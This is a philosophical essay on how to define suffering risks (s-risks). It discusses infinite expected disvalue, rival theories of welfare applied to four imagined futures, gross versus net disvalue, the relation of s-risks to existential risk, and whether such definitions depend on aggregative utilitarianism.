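This model could be wrong. Growth may have to end somewhere, or some physical process could destroy every cluster at once. Wilkinson replies that one would have to be certain the model is wrong, because if it has any probability above zero, the expected value of the whole future is undefined too. The Center's restriction to suffering that people can influence is unlikely to help, because Wilkinson already confines the argument to the part of the universe that our actions could affect.

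D is undefined if disvalue is net and infinite if it is gross, since gross disvalue counts only the bad outcomes. An infinite expectation does not respond to changes in probability. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) illustrates this with the St Petersburg gamble, a one-sided relative of the Pasadena game. On the standard treatment, a half chance of playing it has the same infinite expected value as playing it for certain. Similarly, an event that doubled the probability of every very bad future would leave expected gross disvalue unchanged.

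One of several repairs Wilkinson considers is to accept a kind of risk sensitivity in which extreme outcomes count for less than their full value. This makes the distribution manageable, and Greaves's permission to replace expected value would cover it. But for bad outcomes it requires risk-seeking. With a square-root rule, for example, an even chance of 100 units of suffering or none is preferable to a certainty of 50, and people who worry about s-risks usually have the opposite attitude.

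A less drastic repair is to compare two prospects directly. Relative expectation theory pairs the worst outcome of one prospect with the worst of the other, the median with the median, and so on, and averages the differences. If an event adds 100 units of disvalue to every possible future, the result is 100 units, even though neither prospect has an expected value. In such cases the method gives the definition a numerator, but it can't supply the denominator, which is not a comparison between two similar prospects. With gross disvalue, the denominator is still infinite, so any finite catastrophe is a vanishingly small fraction of it.

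Wilkinson's preferred theory, invariant value theory, removes equal amounts of probability from both ends of the distribution, calculates the expectation of the rest, and takes the limit as the amount removed approaches zero. In the symmetrical version of his model, the good and the bad cancel, so the future has a value of exactly zero. That result is a success for his purposes, but it means that a definition that divides by the future's net disvalue would be dividing by zero.

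One could also calculate the fraction with a cut-off in place and then gradually relax the cut-off. The result depends on the kind of cut-off. Suppose an event doubles the probability of each very large amount of suffering in Wilkinson's model. If one ignores all amounts above some limit and then raises the limit, expected gross disvalue doubles. If one instead ignores the worst outcomes, up to a chosen total probability, and then lowers that probability, it quadruples. Wilkinson defends the second kind of cut-off because it treats symmetrical prospects symmetrically, but that defence doesn't apply to gross disvalue, which has only one side.

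*Evaluating the Infinite* proposes infinite numbers that respond to probability, so that a 50% chance of the St Petersburg gamble is worth half as much as the gamble itself. This would restore sensible ratios between infinite prospects, although a finite catastrophe would still be an infinitely small part of an infinite total. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) explores an alternative to expected value based on stochastic dominance. One prospect dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one level. Stochastic dominance can rank some prospects that have no expected value, but it doesn't measure how much better one is than another, so it can't be used to calculate a fraction.

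These problems affect the absolute definitions less, because their benchmark, the suffering on Earth so far, is finite. The definitions require only the difference an event makes, and relative expectation theory can give that difference when the event adds a finite amount to every possible future.

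## What counts as disvalue if no theory of welfare is assumed?

The parallel definition lets its users decide what counts as "disvalue". Rival theories of welfare mostly count the same miserable lives as bad, so the choice between them rarely matters in everyday cases. Their differences are easier to see in imagined futures where pain, frustrated desires and the loss of freedom do not all occur together.

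Four hypothetical futures each contain a trillion minds, or systems that behave like minds, that last for a million years. In Torment, the minds are in severe pain and desperately want it to stop. In Thwarted Hopes, the minds are contented, but what each wants most has failed to happen, and none will ever find out. For instance, they might have devoted their lives to a colony around a distant star that a natural disaster has already wiped out. In Happy Servitude, the minds are contented slaves whose owners deceive them about almost everything, including their enslavement. In Empty Machines, the systems shrink from damage, send distress signals and try to escape, as suffering beings would, but they have no conscious experience.

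### How the theories judge the four futures

For a hedonist, only Torment contains anything bad. The minds in Thwarted Hopes and Happy Servitude feel fine, and it doesn't matter that they are wrong about their situation. They could perhaps have felt a lot better, but a lack of pleasure isn't disvalue. Empty Machines contains no feelings, so a hedonist has nothing to assess there.

A desire theorist agrees about Torment, because the minds want their pain to stop, but thinks Thwarted Hopes is terrible as well. Gloor (2017) points out in *Tranquilism* that people who have goals want the world to actually go well by those goals, not just to believe that it does. Happy Servitude is harder to judge. If the slaves want freedom and the truth, and falsely believe they have both, their desires are frustrated. But if their owners designed them to want only to obey and to care nothing for the truth,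 they have everything they want. Some desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. Even then, Happy Servitude might not count as bad, since a mind built to love obedience could still love it after learning the facts.

A desire theorist's view of Empty Machines should depend on what a desire is. In *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering*, the philosopher Michael Brady suggests, while discussing infants, that desires are perhaps functional states that incline a creature to seek some goal. By that standard the machines have desires too, and those desires are going unmet. A desire theorist who accepts this must either count Empty Machines as bad or hold that only the desires of conscious beings matter.

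In *Minimalist versions of objective list theories of wellbeing*, Vinding gives knowledge, health, virtuous conduct, achievement and autonomy as typical entries on an objective list. Happy Servitude does badly on autonomy and knowledge. Thwarted Hopes does badly on achievement, and its minds are also ignorant of something very important to them. Torment ruins health, and most lists would presumably also have an entry for pain. Empty Machines can do badly on a list only if some of its entries don't presuppose awareness. Autonomy and knowledge may well presuppose it, but a theory that ties welfare to proper functioning might not.

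Tranquilism is Gloor's own account of what makes experiences good or bad. He bases it on the Buddhist idea that contentment is among the best experiences and on Epicurus's view that the goal of a happy life is an untroubled soul. According to tranquilism, a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving for change. A craving is a conscious need for something about the present experience to be different, and the stronger it is, the worse the experience. The scale therefore has no values above zero, and a quiet afternoon and the most intense pleasure both score zero, which is perfect, if neither involves a craving.

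Torment is bad for a tranquilist because the minds crave an end to their pain. Gloor accepts that pain without such a craving would not be bad, and cites pain asymbolia, a condition in which people report feeling pain but are not bothered by it. Thwarted Hopes and Happy Servitude contain perfect experiences, so a tranquilist finds nothing bad in the experiences themselves. Empty Machines contains no cravings, because cravings are conscious by definition, and Gloor gives unconsciousness the same value as an experience without cravings. However, he proposes tranquilism only as a theory of experiences, and says it is compatible with pluralist views on which achieving one's goals matters too. A tranquilist who holds such a view can still find Thwarted Hopes bad because goals go unachieved.

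| Future | Hedonism | Desire theories | Objective-list theories | Tranquilism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torment | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Thwarted Hopes | Not bad | Bad | Probably bad | Not bad |
| Happy Servitude | Not bad | Depends on what the slaves want | Bad | Not bad |
| Empty Machines | Not bad | Depends on whether desires require consciousness | Depends on the list | Not bad |

Theories of welfare can differ enormously about how much disvalue an event adds. If an event E turns a future of contented, successful minds into Thwarted Hopes, then D(E) − D(not-E) is zero for a hedonist and astronomical for a desire theorist, even if they agree about every fact.

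### Could something suffer without being conscious?

In *Nonconscious Cognitive Suffering*, Umbrello and Sorgner (2019) argue that Empty Machines could suffer. They discuss s-risks from AI systems that have sensors and act in the physical world, and claim that such a system could suffer without being conscious, provided that its cognition is advanced enough.

Umbrello and Sorgner start from the work of N. Katherine Hayles, a literary theorist who uses "nonconscious cognition" for brain processing that is inaccessible to awareness but that consciousness depends on. To show that cognition and consciousness can be separated, they cite an experiment in which people count the passes in a basketball video and fail to notice a gorilla that comes on screen. Following the philosopher Avishai Margalit, they choose humiliation as a kind of suffering that belongs to cognition. In humiliation, one party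 places itself above another with contempt, and the other realises that it is not getting the respect it thinks it deserves. This can happen without physical pain. They describe the realisation as a pain linked to cognition rather than to consciousness, which a machine might therefore have. Their example is a care robot whose patient disregards its medical advice. The robot's purpose is to give advice, so the patient's behaviour debases that purpose.

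The weak step in the argument is the inference from "not physical" to "not conscious". Grief isn't a physical pain either, but people feel it, and humiliation seems to hurt people because they are aware of it. The gorilla experiment shows at most that the brain can process something a person doesn't notice. It doesn't show that this processing can be bad for anyone. Umbrello and Sorgner also appeal to signs of pain in fetuses from about 20 weeks, before the brain has fully developed. But if a fetus feels pain, it is conscious to that extent, and if it only reacts, the reaction may be a reflex. They mention that fetuses without a brain react in the same way. They also call their proposal "wholly speculative" and admit that they have no comprehensive account of suffering outside consciousness.

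*Pragmatically reframing ethics* defends the opposite view, that nothing matters except to beings who can feel, so a galaxy of Empty Machines would be no worse than a galaxy of rocks. Even in humans, behaviour is a poor guide to feeling, since we pull a hand away from a hot burner before the pain registers.

Because the description of Empty Machines rules out consciousness, any remaining disagreement about it is about values. With real systems, people would more often disagree about the facts. In his talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel worries that the first artificial minds might be "voiceless", unable to communicate in written language, so that people could make large numbers of them suffer without noticing. Expected disvalue can account for this doubt. If someone thinks there is a one in ten chance that the systems are conscious, and that they would then be as badly off as the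 minds in Torment, the future has a tenth of Torment's disvalue in expectation. Umbrello and Sorgner's claim can't be handled this way, because no discovery about the machines would settle it. One would have to give some weight to a moral theory one doubts, which raises further problems.

### Leaving the word open

We could respond to these disagreements by letting each person's own theory determine what "disvalue" means, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord do with "value" and Gloor does with his downside risks. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor lists several commitments that might lead people to focus on preventing bad things, such as tranquilism, versions of hedonism that give suffering extra weight, and objective list theories that include preventing rights violations. He also lists antifrustrationism, which the website Socrethics explains by quoting the philosopher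 Christoph Fehige. On this view, a frustrated preference is bad but a satisfied one has no value in itself.

When Cotton-Barratt and Ord announced their definition online, a commenter complained that it "just transfers all the burden onto the word 'value'", a slippery word that people interpret in wildly different ways. The commenter said that for Christians, irrefutable proof that the story of Jesus was a hoax would count as an existential catastrophe. The discussion also included a contrast with extinction, which either happens or doesn't, regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

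One of the pair replied that they had left value subjective on purpose, but had specified objective probabilities so that finding something out would not itself be a catastrophe. This answers the hoax example, because if the religion is false, believers never had eternal life to lose, and the proof changes only what they expect. But the complaint still holds with a better example. Suppose someone thinks that losing one's faith is the worst thing that can happen to a person, whether or not the faith is true. If disvalue is whatever is bad under the user's theory, a peaceful and happy galaxy of atheists would be a suffering catastrophe under that person's theory.

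Another commenter defended the definition by arguing that people can discuss expected value unambiguously as long as they tell each other correctly what they value. That seems right, but it means that "this is an s-risk" is an incomplete statement unless the listener knows what the speaker values. If "disvalue" is left open, a hedonist and a desire theorist could both support work against s-risks and discover later that they wanted to prevent different futures. The name would also mislead, since most people would not call the contented minds in Thwarted Hopes victims of a suffering risk. Gloor's separate term for the wider category avoids that problem.

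### When missing bliss counts as bad

Some definitions of disvalue would make the concept of suffering risks useless. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding writes that he considered the absence of sentient life tragic when he was a classical utilitarian. He reasoned that death is bad and results in less sentient life than there would otherwise have been. Failing to create a happy person has the same result, so he concluded that it must be just as bad. Not creating an enormous happy population then seemed to him, in some ways, morally equivalent to genocide.

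Suppose someone with this view measures disvalue by how far the future falls short of the best possible one, which contains 1,000 units of happiness. Let E be a peaceful decision never to leave Earth. The future will contain 10 units of happiness if E happens and an expected 500 if it doesn't, and nobody suffers either way. The shortfall is therefore 990 with E and an expected 500 without it. If E has a probability of one half, the expected shortfall is 745, and E accounts for 490 ÷ 745, or about two thirds, of all expected disvalue. If α is 50%, E counts as a suffering catastrophe even though it harms nobody.

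Measuring disvalue as a shortfall would bring back the confusion that the term "s-risk" was invented to remove. A shortfall is a fixed maximum minus the value of the future, so an event that lowers the future's expected value raises the expected shortfall by the same amount. Painless extinction could therefore count as an s-risk just because it prevents happiness.

For an empty universe to have no disvalue, however much happiness it could have held, the definition has to require any theory of welfare used with it to separate bads from absent goods and count only the bads. A classical utilitarian can do this without changing any moral views. Vinding no longer thinks that an absence of sentience is tragic. He now believes that death is bad because of the suffering and frustrated preferences it involves, and that someone who never exists has neither.

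Tranquilists can clearly distinguish disvalue from missing pleasure. Gloor imagines lying in a comfortable bed at three in the morning and learning that the most intense pleasure of one's life is available a minute's walk away through the cold. The pleasure would last two hours, and one would have forgotten it by the next day. According to tranquilism, staying in bed is perfectly fine. Missing the pleasure becomes a problem only for someone who starts to crave it, and then the craving is bad. The Center for Reducing Suffering uses "minimalist" more broadly for views that define a better life entirely through the absence of sources of ill-being. These views have no independent goods to separate from disvalue.

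Objective-list theories are harder to accommodate. Vinding explains that a minimalist version can keep essentially the same list but reinterpret each good as the absence of a bad. The slaves in Happy Servitude then have the bad of subjection, rather than lacking the good of autonomy as they would on a standard list. For a fixed group of people, both versions can rank lives the same way, yet Happy Servitude contains a trillion minds' worth of disvalue on the minimalist version and possibly none on the standard one. The definition therefore depends on the distinction between having a bad and lacking a good, which objective-list theorists may never have needed when comparing lives.

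Perhaps a lack should count as bad only if somebody goes without. This excludes the empty universe, but not the modestly happy people who stayed on Earth, who all go without bliss they might have had. An objective-list theorist seems to need a level for each item below which a lack becomes a misfortune. Nobody is badly off for not knowing how many grains of sand are on a beach, but someone who is wrong about whether they are a slave is badly off. The level for knowledge must lie somewhere between these cases, and people will disagree about where.

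### Keeping to suffering

Daniel claims that all plausible value systems count suffering as undesirable, other things being equal. This suggests a more modest kind of neutrality, in which the definition could include only suffering rather than everything that is bad under any theory. Of the four futures, only torment is bad under all the theories. Gloor's definition is open, but he also relies on this common ground when he describes the minds in his galactic disaster as living in conditions "evaluated as bad by all plausible means of evaluation".

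Retributivists, who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer, are the obvious exception. A moderate retributivist can accept Daniel's claim, because the suffering might be bad in itself but outweighed by the justice of the punishment, in which case other things are not equal. But a strict retributivist thinks that if a murderer suffers exactly as much as he deserves, his suffering is not bad in any way, and the world would be worse without it. Anyone who still says that all plausible views agree has to call strict retributivism implausible, which is itself a controversial moral judgment.

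Remorse raises a similar difficulty, even when no one is punished. Brady (2022) argues in *Suffering as Experiential* that someone who feels only mild guilt after doing something terribly wrong is responding inappropriately, because such wrongdoing calls for real suffering. In a later article, he goes further and treats fitting remorse as intrinsically good, because being against what is bad is part of virtue. But he also accepts that suffering is in one respect bad for the sufferer, because it hurts. Remorse can be bad in that respect and good in another, so his view is compatible with Daniel's claim, provided that "other things being equal" means "in one respect".

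Strict retributivism makes little difference to the usual examples of s-risks. Animals on other planets have done nothing to deserve starvation, and Greta did nothing to deserve her months alone. Retributivists and their opponents disagree only about futures that contain astronomical numbers of wrongdoers, each of whom receives the right punishment. Restricting the definition to undeserved suffering would satisfy retributivists, but people who don't believe in desert would object that those futures are as bad as Torment, so the definition can't be neutral in this one case.

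### What suffering is

Limiting the definition to suffering also assumes that people mean the same thing by the word. Philosophers have offered quite different accounts of suffering, which Brady sorts into three families using a scheme from Brent Kious.

The simplest accounts identify suffering with a feeling. Jamie Mayerfeld, in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999), uses the word for "a state of feeling bad overall" at a particular moment. A standard objection is that no single feeling seems to be present in every case. Kauppinen (2019), in *The World According to Suffering*, contrasts his own wisdom tooth trouble with Andrew Solomon's description of major depression, in which Solomon's present consisted only of anticipating future pain. It is hard to say what distinctive sensation these experiences share, if any.

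Other accounts bring in the sufferer's attitudes. For Brady, suffering is an unpleasant experience together with an active desire that it stop. His account closely resembles Gloor's tranquilism, although Gloor is explaining what makes an experience bad rather than defining the word "suffering". Eric Cassell's older and more demanding account, from a 1982 article on medicine, defines suffering as severe distress about events that threaten to destroy one's intactness as a person.

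Objective accounts don't require the sufferer to feel anything. Jennifer Corns defines suffering as significant disruption to agency. Agency here includes biological, psychological and social forms, as well as particular roles such as parent or runner. If colleagues secretly undermine a manager's position, the manager suffers on this account without knowing it. Stan van Hooft treats suffering as the opposite of flourishing, so someone can suffer when a purely bodily function fails unnoticed. SPICe Spotlight (2024), a blog of the Scottish Parliament's research service, published a summary of work that applies the disrupted-agency definition to health and social care policy.

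The choice between these accounts changes which futures contain suffering. Thwarted Hopes and Happy Servitude contain none under Mayerfeld's definition or Brady's. Under Corns's definition, Happy Servitude very probably contains a great deal, and Thwarted Hopes may contain some, since its minds have lost the project they organised their lives around. Empty Machines might also contain suffering under Corns's definition if agency doesn't require consciousness. But a hedonist who accepted that definition would have to deny that all suffering is bad, because some of it would be unfelt. Daniel's claim is plausible only if suffering means something felt. A broader meaning covers more of what people care about, but fewer people will agree that everything it covers is bad.

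There are also good reasons to prefer the narrower meaning. Corns argues that everyday language supports the broader one, because a person can suffer a financial loss as well as a headache. Brady replies that a coastline can suffer erosion and a chair can suffer strain, though neither is an agent. He also points out that falling in love disrupts a person's sleep, appetite, thinking and friendships, yet is almost the opposite of suffering. His best argument for present purposes concerns why suffering is bad. Pain costs Britain's health service billions of pounds a year and can wreck a person's plans, but it is bad in itself because it hurts, not because of these effects.

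Even accounts that require a feeling disagree about whether the beings most likely to be involved can suffer. Cassell's account implies that newborns can't, since they have no sense of themselves as persons with a future, and most animals would presumably fail the same test. Wildlife on a million planets would then involve no suffering, however much pain the animals were in. Corns doubts whether infants and animals could meet Brady's conditions either, because they would need desires about their own desires. Brady answers that they only have to mind an unpleasant experience, as a one-year-old minds a loud noise. A simpler creature might have raw feelings but no desires about them, in which case it could suffer by Mayerfeld's definition but not by Brady's.

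A definition limited to suffering can avoid most of these disputes by requiring an experience that is severe, feels bad and is one the individual wants to end. Torment meets that condition on nearly every account, although Cassell would add that its minds must be persons. The drawback is that the formula then measures expected suffering, which for many people is only part of expected disvalue. Suppose an event would add 100 units of suffering to a future expected to hold 150. That is two thirds of the total, so the event easily qualifies as a suffering catastrophe. But a desire theorist may believe that the same future also holds 10,000 units of frustrated desire that nobody will ever feel. For that person, the event accounts for about 1% of expected disvalue.

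## Does a mostly good future with much suffering in it count?

Futures like Torment, in which every mind suffers, are probably rare. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor says that most futures with a lot of suffering may also contain some happiness, or even be mostly happy. His main example of a mixed future has an astronomically large population, of which 99% are very well off and 1% suffer greatly. In his talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel imagines a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Gloor and Daniel both count these futures as s-risks and accept that many people would still think them worth having.

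### Gross and net disvalue

Suppose that Gloor's future contains a trillion lives, and that each good life has a value of +10 and each bad life a value of −100. (A realistic case would have far more lives, but the proportions would be the same.) The 990 billion good lives are worth 9.9 trillion units in total. The 10 billion bad lives contain 1 trillion units of disvalue, which is the future's gross disvalue. The net value is +8.9 trillion, so the future is very good by the net measure.

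Someone who thinks suffering matters ten times as much as happiness would count the bad lives as 10 trillion units, making the net value −0.1 trillion. With a weight of 100, it would be −90.1 trillion. Daniel doesn't say how intense the suffering and happiness in his universe are, but if they are equally intense, the net value falls to zero when suffering counts three times as much as happiness.

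With the gross measure, people who weight suffering differently can still agree on what counts as an s-risk. Let E be a decision to settle space that leads to Gloor's future. Suppose E has a probability of one half, and the only alternative is painless extinction. E adds 1 trillion units of gross disvalue to a future that was expected to hold half a trillion, so the fraction in the parallel definition is 2. For someone who weights suffering tenfold, E adds 10 trillion units to an expected 5 trillion, and the fraction is again 2. As long as a single weight applies to all suffering, it cancels out of the fraction. Both people can agree that E is an s-risk, although one hopes for E and the other would slightly prefer extinction.

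With net disvalue, the fraction is also 2 for both people, but for the person who weights happiness and suffering equally, this is only because both net disvalues are negative (−8.9 trillion divided by −4.45 trillion). The definition must therefore also require E to increase net disvalue, which makes E an s-risk only for the other person.

Gross disvalue also depends on whether we subtract the bad from the good within each life. The values +10 and −100 are net figures for whole lives. Suppose each good life contains 12 units of good and 2 units of bad. If we count the bad experiences in good lives, gross disvalue rises by 1.98 trillion units, and the ordinary troubles of happy people make up about two thirds of the total. A severity condition would exclude most of these troubles. Without one, the definition has to specify whether a bad hour in a good life counts.

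### Removing the suffering without removing the future

The gross and net measures conflict over E because E causes both the happiness and the suffering. They agree about more specific events. Gloor imagines a future that is utopian in many respects, but in which part of the population suffers because of some problem X. If solving X made the 10 billion miserable people as happy as everyone else, gross disvalue would fall by 1 trillion units and net value would rise by 1.1 trillion.

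Gloor thinks people with virtually any values have an interest in solving X in this way. Only a few would approve of preventing the suffering by preventing the whole future, and he advises against such solutions, partly for the sake of cooperation. This is a reason to describe s-risks as narrowly as possible, because people who disagree about whether to settle space can still agree that leaving X unsolved would be terrible. But a narrow description isn't always available, since the same decision may make both the happiness and the suffering possible.

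### Upside-focused and downside-focused views

Gloor calls a value system downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. Upside-focused views give more importance to achieving very good futures, such as a utopia with vast numbers of happy beings. He illustrates the difference with a "flawed paradise", where most lives are happy but perhaps 1% are constantly miserable. Upside-focused views rank it close to a perfect paradise that spans many galaxies. Weakly downside-focused views rank it about equal to business as usual on Earth, and strongly downside-focused views rank it much nearer to a galaxy full of suffering.

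These labels depend on empirical beliefs as well as values. Classical utilitarians, who give happiness and suffering equal weight, are upside-focused if they think there is more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. If they became convinced that the future would be very bad and that attempts to fill it with happiness would almost certainly fail, they would become downside-focused without changing their values.

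Gloor estimates that a view is clearly downside-focused if it makes reducing extreme suffering 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating optimised happiness. He adds that such ratios mean little unless one specifies what is being compared. In the trillion-life example, a weight of ten corresponds to a ratio of 100, because a bad life is already ten times as far from zero as a good one. One miserable life then cancels out 100 happy ones, so this future, with 99 happy lives for each miserable one, counts as slightly worse than nothing.

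A reader objected online that the downside-focused category covers too many different moralities. Some people in it think only suffering counts, and might welcome the end of the world. Others give suffering some extra weight, but would usually want humanity to survive and flourish. Those who give it only a little extra weight will agree with classical utilitarians about nearly every outcome, and have far more in common with them than with people who think happiness counts for nothing. Gloor replied that views about the long-term future fall roughly into two clusters according to the work they support. That is a good reason to use the labels as a guide to priorities, but they describe a person's values too loosely to be used in a definition of s-risks. A net definition would need the person's exchange rate between happiness and suffering, and a gross definition doesn't need the labels.

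### Existential risks and fates worse than extinction

Daniel allows an exception to his claim that s-risks are existential risks, in a passage that the Center on Long-Term Risk updated in 2019. Someone might think that his mixed universe fulfils the potential in Bostrom's definition because its happiness outweighs its suffering. For that person, an s-risk would have been realised without an existential catastrophe. One could reply that humanity could probably do better than a universe with so much misery, so it would not have fulfilled its potential, and that how far it fell short depends on how much the misery matters.

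Greaves's definition, which measures lost expected value, allows a more exact comparison. Suppose a perfect future with a trillion lives, each at +10, seemed almost certain until problem X arose and reduced 1% of those lives to −100. The table shows how X changes the future's value at three weights for suffering, with a loss of 50% as the threshold for an existential catastrophe.

| Weight of suffering | Net value of the future | Share of value lost | Existential catastrophe? | Worse than extinction? |
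|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8.9 trillion | 11% | No | No |
| 5 | +4.9 trillion | 51% | Yes | No |
| 10 | −0.1 trillion | 101% | Yes | Yes |

If disvalue is counted gross, X is an s-risk at all three weights, since it accounts for nearly all the suffering that anyone expects. Whether it is also an existential catastrophe depends on the exchange rate between happiness and suffering. Painless extinction can be an existential catastrophe without being an s-risk. Extinction and s-risks can also occur together, as in ignoranceprior and colleagues' example of an AI system that wipes out humanity and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations.

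The last column of the table corresponds to another term, hyperexistential risk. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), Yudkowsky uses it for AI systems whose outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. But ignoranceprior and colleagues use it more generally for "fates worse than death" on an astronomical scale. They suggest that all s-risks are arguably hyperexistential, because a universe filled with severe suffering would probably be worse than death.

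That is a good argument if the universe contains nothing else. But the 99-to-1 future also meets their definition of an s-risk if it has enough people in it, and it is worse than extinction only on views that give suffering enough weight. To decide whether a risk is hyperexistential, we have to compare the net value of the whole outcome with that of extinction. A fate worse than extinction also doesn't have to involve suffering. A desire theorist might prefer an empty universe to Thwarted Hopes, even though its minds are contented.

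### Is a mixed outcome a disaster?

Knutsson points out that "risk" and "disaster" are evaluative words. A disaster is something very bad, and a risk involves something unwanted. Whether a mixed outcome is a disaster, despite all the fortunate lives in it, is therefore a question about values. Knutsson thinks it is a disaster. He doubts that positive value exists, but he also argues to people who believe in it that imposing a risk of extreme harm seems especially wrong when the victims haven't consented, the benefits go to somebody else, and those benefits don't relieve anything bad. He thinks risking astronomical suffering to create happy people would meet all three conditions.

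Someone who thinks the 99-to-1 future is wonderful will probably resist the word "disaster", but they have less reason to resist "risk". A patient can talk about the risks of an operation and still be sure it is worth having, but few people would call a successful operation a disaster because it left a scar. Similarly, an enthusiast for space settlement can accept that it carries an s-risk. The term "suffering catastrophe" is harder for them to accept, unless it means only that an event brings about a great deal of disvalue, whether or not the event is bad overall.

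### When the whole is not the sum of its parts

To calculate gross disvalue, one has to assess the bad parts of a future separately from the good parts. Holists doubt that this is always possible. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic unities. For example, he thought that wickedness and the pain of punishment are both bad, but that the two together may be less bad than the wickedness alone.

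In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest that the value of the future may be more like a product than a sum. They compare it to the life of someone for whom everything is excellent except that they have chronic pain. That person's wellbeing may be closer to the level of an ordinary life than to that of the best lives. If pain makes everything else in a life worth less, we can't say how much it lowers the life's value without knowing what else the life contains.

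The problem is sharper for theories that limit how good or bad a future can be. Suppose x units of good add x ÷ (1 + x) to a future's value, a contribution that approaches 1 but never reaches it, and x units of bad subtract the same amount. A future with 1,000 units of good and 1 unit of bad then has a value of about 0.5 if we apply the formula to the good and the bad separately, but 0.999 if we subtract the bad from the good first and apply the formula to the result.

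On the separate method, 1 unit of bad always lowers a future's value by 0.5. On the joint method, that unit has a value of −0.5 by itself, but removing it from a future with 1,000 units of good improves that future by only about a millionth. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the separate method more natural and the joint method quite implausible. Gloor is more sympathetic to assessing the world as a whole. He suggests that on such a view, great discoveries or a high density of good things relative to bad could raise the value of an entire history, so people might be able to care greatly about suffering without welcoming extinction.

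Moore's holism is largely compatible with the gross measure, because he thought that a part keeps the same intrinsic value in every whole, so one can still add up the bad parts. If the combination is bad in some further way, as extreme misery next to extreme luxury might be, that can count as additional disvalue. Other holists believe that context changes the value of the part. They might say that grief for a friend isn't bad at all, because it belongs to a loving friendship.

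These holists can instead compare the actual future as a whole with one that is as similar as possible but without the suffering. The disvalue of the suffering is then the amount by which the second future is better, so they never have to value a part in isolation. They should reach the right verdict on problem X, since virtually everyone prefers the future in which X is solved. However, this only ensures that people agree the suffering is bad. They may still disagree about how bad it is, and someone who uses the joint method could regard it as a tiny flaw.

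The comparison also fails when we can't remove the suffering without losing the good, as with grief and friendship. But the usual examples of s-risks involve suffering that isn't part of what makes anyone else's life good, such as an animal's starvation on a distant planet or Greta's months of solitary confinement. Such suffering might be necessary for other people's happiness, but gross disvalue includes it even if that happiness is worth it.

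## Does the definition commit its user to aggregative utilitarianism?

Most of the calculations so far have multiplied the badness of a life by the number of individuals who live it. In Gloor's mixed future, for example, 10 billion miserable lives at 100 units of disvalue each added up to a trillion units. Utilitarians assess outcomes this way, so someone who rejects utilitarianism might suspect that the concept of an s-risk depends on it.

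### The parts of utilitarianism

Aggregative utilitarianism combines four claims: only welfare matters in itself, the rightness of an act depends only on its outcome, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare, and we ought to bring about the largest sum we can. People can accept some of these and reject others. An egalitarian might agree that the rightness of an act depends only on its outcome but think a smaller total is better if people share it more equally.

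No definition of s-risks depends on the claim that only welfare matters. Definitions limited to suffering leave open whether other things are bad too. The parallel definition and Gloor's downside risks explicitly allow for other bads. Greaves likewise accepts that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could in principle count as an existential catastrophe.

The definitions classify events by their outcomes, but people can use them without believing that only outcomes matter. Someone who thinks it wrong to torture one innocent being to prevent an s-risk can still think the s-risk would be far worse than the torture. A measure of disvalue can't capture this person's whole view. Even if it counts rights violations as disvalue, violating one right to prevent five violations makes the outcome better, yet many people who believe in rights would refuse to do it. They refuse because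 of a belief about how to act, which a definition of s-risks doesn't have to include.

For the same reason, the definition doesn't require anyone to maximise anything. Calling an event an s-risk is a judgement about how bad it would be. What we should do about it also depends on how likely it is, what prevention would cost, whom the prevention would harm, and how much morality can demand of us.

Summation is harder to set aside. The absolute definitions compare the suffering of one vast group with that of another, and the relative ones require a share of a total. Expected disvalue also involves addition, but across possible outcomes rather than individuals. It can be calculated with any method of assigning disvalue to an outcome, including methods that don't sum welfare.

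### Four ways to measure the same lives

The table gives the disvalue of three hypothetical populations on four measures. X has 1,000,000 lives at a welfare level of −1, Y has 100 lives at −100, and Z has 10,000,000 lives at −100.

| Measure | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Number of lives below −50 | 0 | 100 | 10,000,000 |
| Sum of squares | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000,000 |
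| Worst-off life | 1 | 100 | 100 |

By the sum, X is a hundred times as bad as Y. Someone who cares only about severe suffering can instead count the lives below −50, which makes Y worse because X has none. Squaring the figures before adding them gives extra weight to the worse off and makes X and Y equally bad. The three measures each rank X and Y differently, but Z is vastly worse than either on all of them.

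They will also agree about some s-risks but not others. Suppose the future will contain X whatever happens, and an almost certain event E would add Y. The parallel definition uses the event's share of expected disvalue, which for E is about 1% by the sum, 50% by the squares and 100% by the count. If E would add Z instead, its share is at least 99.9% by all three.

Maximin, which judges an outcome only by its worst-off life, gives a different result. An event that turns Y into Z puts another 9,999,900 individuals in the same terrible condition, but the worst-off life is no worse than before, so disvalue doesn't change. The word "astronomical" therefore has no meaning for someone who uses this rule. Leximin refines the rule by breaking ties with the next worst-off life, then the next, and so on. It does rank Z below Y if we add enough lives at zero to make the populations equal in size. But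 the number of individuals who suffer then matters only for breaking ties, and a single life at −101 would be worse than all of Z.

Average utilitarianism raises a similar problem. Y and Z both have an average of −100, so an average utilitarian who considers each population by itself can't say that Z is worse. If each shares its universe with a billion lives at zero, the averages become about −0.00001 and −1, and Z is again much worse. An average utilitarian can therefore use the concept of an s-risk only by taking into account the proportion who suffer.

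The count and the squares are not sums of welfare, but they still assign each life a number and add the numbers up. Some egalitarian measures don't. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, discuss measures that rank people from worst off to best off and give more weight to the worse off. In one example with four people, the weights are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. If everyone has a welfare level of 1, the score is 1. Changing two people's levels to 5 and 0 lowers the score to 13/16. But if the other two people are at 0, the same change raises the score from 4/16 to 5/16. Whether the change is an improvement therefore depends on how well off the unaffected people are, which cannot happen with a sum.

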